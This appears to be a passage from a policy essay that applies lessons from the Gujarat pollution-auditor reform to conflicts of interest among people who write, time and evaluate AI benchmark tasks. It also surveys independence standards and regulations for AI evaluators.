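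Some parts of the reform would probably have failed alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with a flat fee. Without back-checks, auditors could simply keep the higher pay or return it to the factory as a discount. Random assignment without a decent fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

Accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the package, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the experiment, auditors in the new system reported about 0.22 standard deviations more pollution than other auditors. Their reported levels then fell as the factories cleaned up, but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began (95% interval 0.08 to 0.44). Accuracy pay may therefore have added about as much as the other changes.

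This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers didn't randomly choose who got accuracy pay. They also showed auditors their first-year scores to explain the new formula, and some auditors may have become more careful because they saw that someone was comparing the readings. The 80% fall in false reports comes from the end of the second year, so it includes whatever accuracy pay contributed. An evaluator who copied only the first three parts shouldn't expect the full effect.

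The back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. In the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise check at one factory became more accurate at other factories. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Borrowing the design for AI tasks

Under METR's bounty, which paid more for longer tasks, task writers found their own testers, much as factories found their own auditors under Gujarat's old system. But METR paid the bounty itself and lost money on every falsely reported hour, whereas the factories were paying for the false readings. FrontierMath's funding was closer to the Gujarat system, because a company whose models took the test had paid for it.

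Random assignment would be the easiest part to copy, because a tester drawn from a pool couldn't expect more work from the task writer in return for reporting a generous time. A flat fee is harder to copy, because METR can't work out a fair price in advance for a task whose length it doesn't yet know. The researchers in Gujarat could, because an auditor's visit took about a day whatever the readings showed.

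Back-checks would be useful for judging a group of testers but not one person. Going by METR's figure for the noise in single baselines, two honest people's times for the same task differ by more than a factor of three in about a third of cases. If METR repeated 20 of 100 timings, it could detect an average exaggeration of about 64% at two standard errors. Detecting 50% would take about 30 repeats, which would cost $30,000 for ten-hour tasks at $100 an hour.

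Paying testers for accuracy, as the Gujarat scheme paid auditors, would reward luck if each tester timed only one or two tasks. An audit team with ten factories made 30 visits a year, and a 20% sample covered about six of those visits, with up to nine pollutants each. A tester would need dozens of repeated timings to get an equally fair score. METR could instead pay a bonus for complete records and have someone compare a random sample of work logs with the hours claimed.

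Back-checks also have to be likely enough, or the penalty large enough, to deter false timings. Deterring a claim of fifteen hours for a ten-hour bounty task takes a one-in-three chance of detection, which repeating 20% of timings doesn't provide. If only 20% are repeated, getting caught would have to cost the tester and task writer at least $3,000 in future work, as well as the whole fee, to remove the gain. The threat of losing their licences may have deterred Gujarat's auditors in the same way.

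### Companies that sell training data and write tests

The United States bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, and the same kind of conflict arises in AI. Scale AI, which helped organise Humanity's Last Exam, also sells training data to AI developers. Forum AI sells standardised benchmarks, expert evaluation reports and training data. According to *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation*, that data includes sets of expert-written prompts and responses aimed at specific gaps in a model's abilities.

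A company in this position could gain from either result, since a customer whose model does well on its benchmark may buy more data, and a customer whose model does badly can be sold data to fix the weakness. The company may also ask the same experts to write both the training examples and the test questions, and a model could then learn to answer the test even if nobody leaked it. Nobody has measured whether any of this has biased Humanity's Last Exam or Forum AI's benchmarks.

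Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the company's experts stay independent because they work under their own names and have built their reputations over decades. This gives each expert a reason to judge answers honestly, but the company still decides what to test and which results to sell. Reputation can also encourage leniency, as in Gujarat, where factories looked for lenient auditors.

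Copying the auditors' rule exactly wouldn't solve the problem, because it applies to one client at a time. An accounting firm can advise one company and audit another, but a public benchmark tests every major developer's models at once, so a data company that sells to any of them would be testing its own customer. A workable rule might let a data company write public benchmarks if it names its customers, has different people write its training data and its tests, and lets an outsider check for overlap between them. That would be less strict than the medical examiners' ban on test-preparation work, but it would keep more experts available.

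### Standards for AI evaluators

Transluce, a non-profit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations whose founding members include METR. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), evaluators' pay shouldn't depend on their results under AEF-1, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

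AEF-1 applies to some individuals, because it includes a check on employment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who receives a lucrative offer from the developer during an evaluation. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a developer from using future access to its models as a reward.

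An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes some of the personal ties between the forum's members. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Such ties are good reasons for fuller disclosure, but they don't show that any evaluation was wrong.

Most of AEF-1 probably doesn't apply to people who write or time benchmark tasks. The forum designed it for outside evaluations of developers' systems, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, but a contractor may build a task long before anyone tests a particular system on it.

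AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, has a similar limit. The signatories call for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and say that evaluation organisations shouldn't accept any reward that depends on their findings or do other significant business with the developers. METR's bounty wouldn't have broken that rule, because METR was paying, and the amount depended on a task's length rather than a finding about an AI system. FrontierMath's $7,500 reward did depend on an AI model failing, but it went to individual mathematicians, not an evaluation organisation.

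Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for individuals. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the AI company under audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose any shares they own. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public register of interests. A contractor who wrote tests for an audit would have to disclose shares, but the proposal does not specifically cover writers who earn more for harder tasks. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain from greater demand for audits.

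They accept that a ban on contingent fees isn't enough, since an auditor may still want the developer's next contract. They call for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could work like Gujarat's central pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Developers would then no longer pay their evaluators directly, but if the same companies also chose who received the money, they could still favour lenient evaluators over strict ones.

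The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The EU is still working out what independence should involve. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission sought experts for a workshop on the requirements that outside "organisations" should meet, and it has since published a report on the workshop. The call doesn't mention the contractors those organisations hire.

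California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and it has no rules on conflicts of interest among evaluators or task writers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys newer US state and federal bills. A bill that regulates only who may assess a developer would not cover the people who write the tests.

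Canadian government guidance comes closer to covering the people who write and time tasks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to signal potential conflicts in both "the production and reporting" of results, and production could reasonably include writing and timing the tasks. But the guidance only asks for disclosure, and in the coin-jar experiments disclosure made some advisers exaggerate more.

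A PCAOB rule could serve as a model for a more practical way to reach individuals. The PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards* requires the accounting firm to file a form, for each audit report on a public company, about certain people and firms that took part. An AI evaluator could keep a similar record for each task, showing who wrote it, who timed it, who chose the tester and how each person's pay was set. It could publish the record without names so that outsiders could compare the recorded task lengths under different pay schemes.

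### Too few independent experts

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotation as a protection against familiarity and capture, but this would require even more people.

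Evaluators would also find it difficult to meet limits on income from one client, which other professions often set at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with equal income from each client would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, and there may not be ten leading AI developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a higher limit for AI. They would also let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs on an audit, but not lead it.

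The shortage is a good reason to be flexible about experts with rare skills, such as specialists in biological weapons. It is a weaker reason when an evaluator needs someone to time a programming task, because METR's bounty required testers to have only a few years of programming experience. An evaluator could exclude the task writer's friends and business partners and still have thousands of engineers to choose from.

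Changing the incentives can also avoid excluding people. Duflo and colleagues kept Gujarat's existing auditors but changed who assigned and paid them, and in both years they had more volunteers than they could use. That approach would work for an AI evaluator whose only stake is the fee, but not for one who owns shares in the developer or has strong views about AI, since those interests remain no matter who pays.
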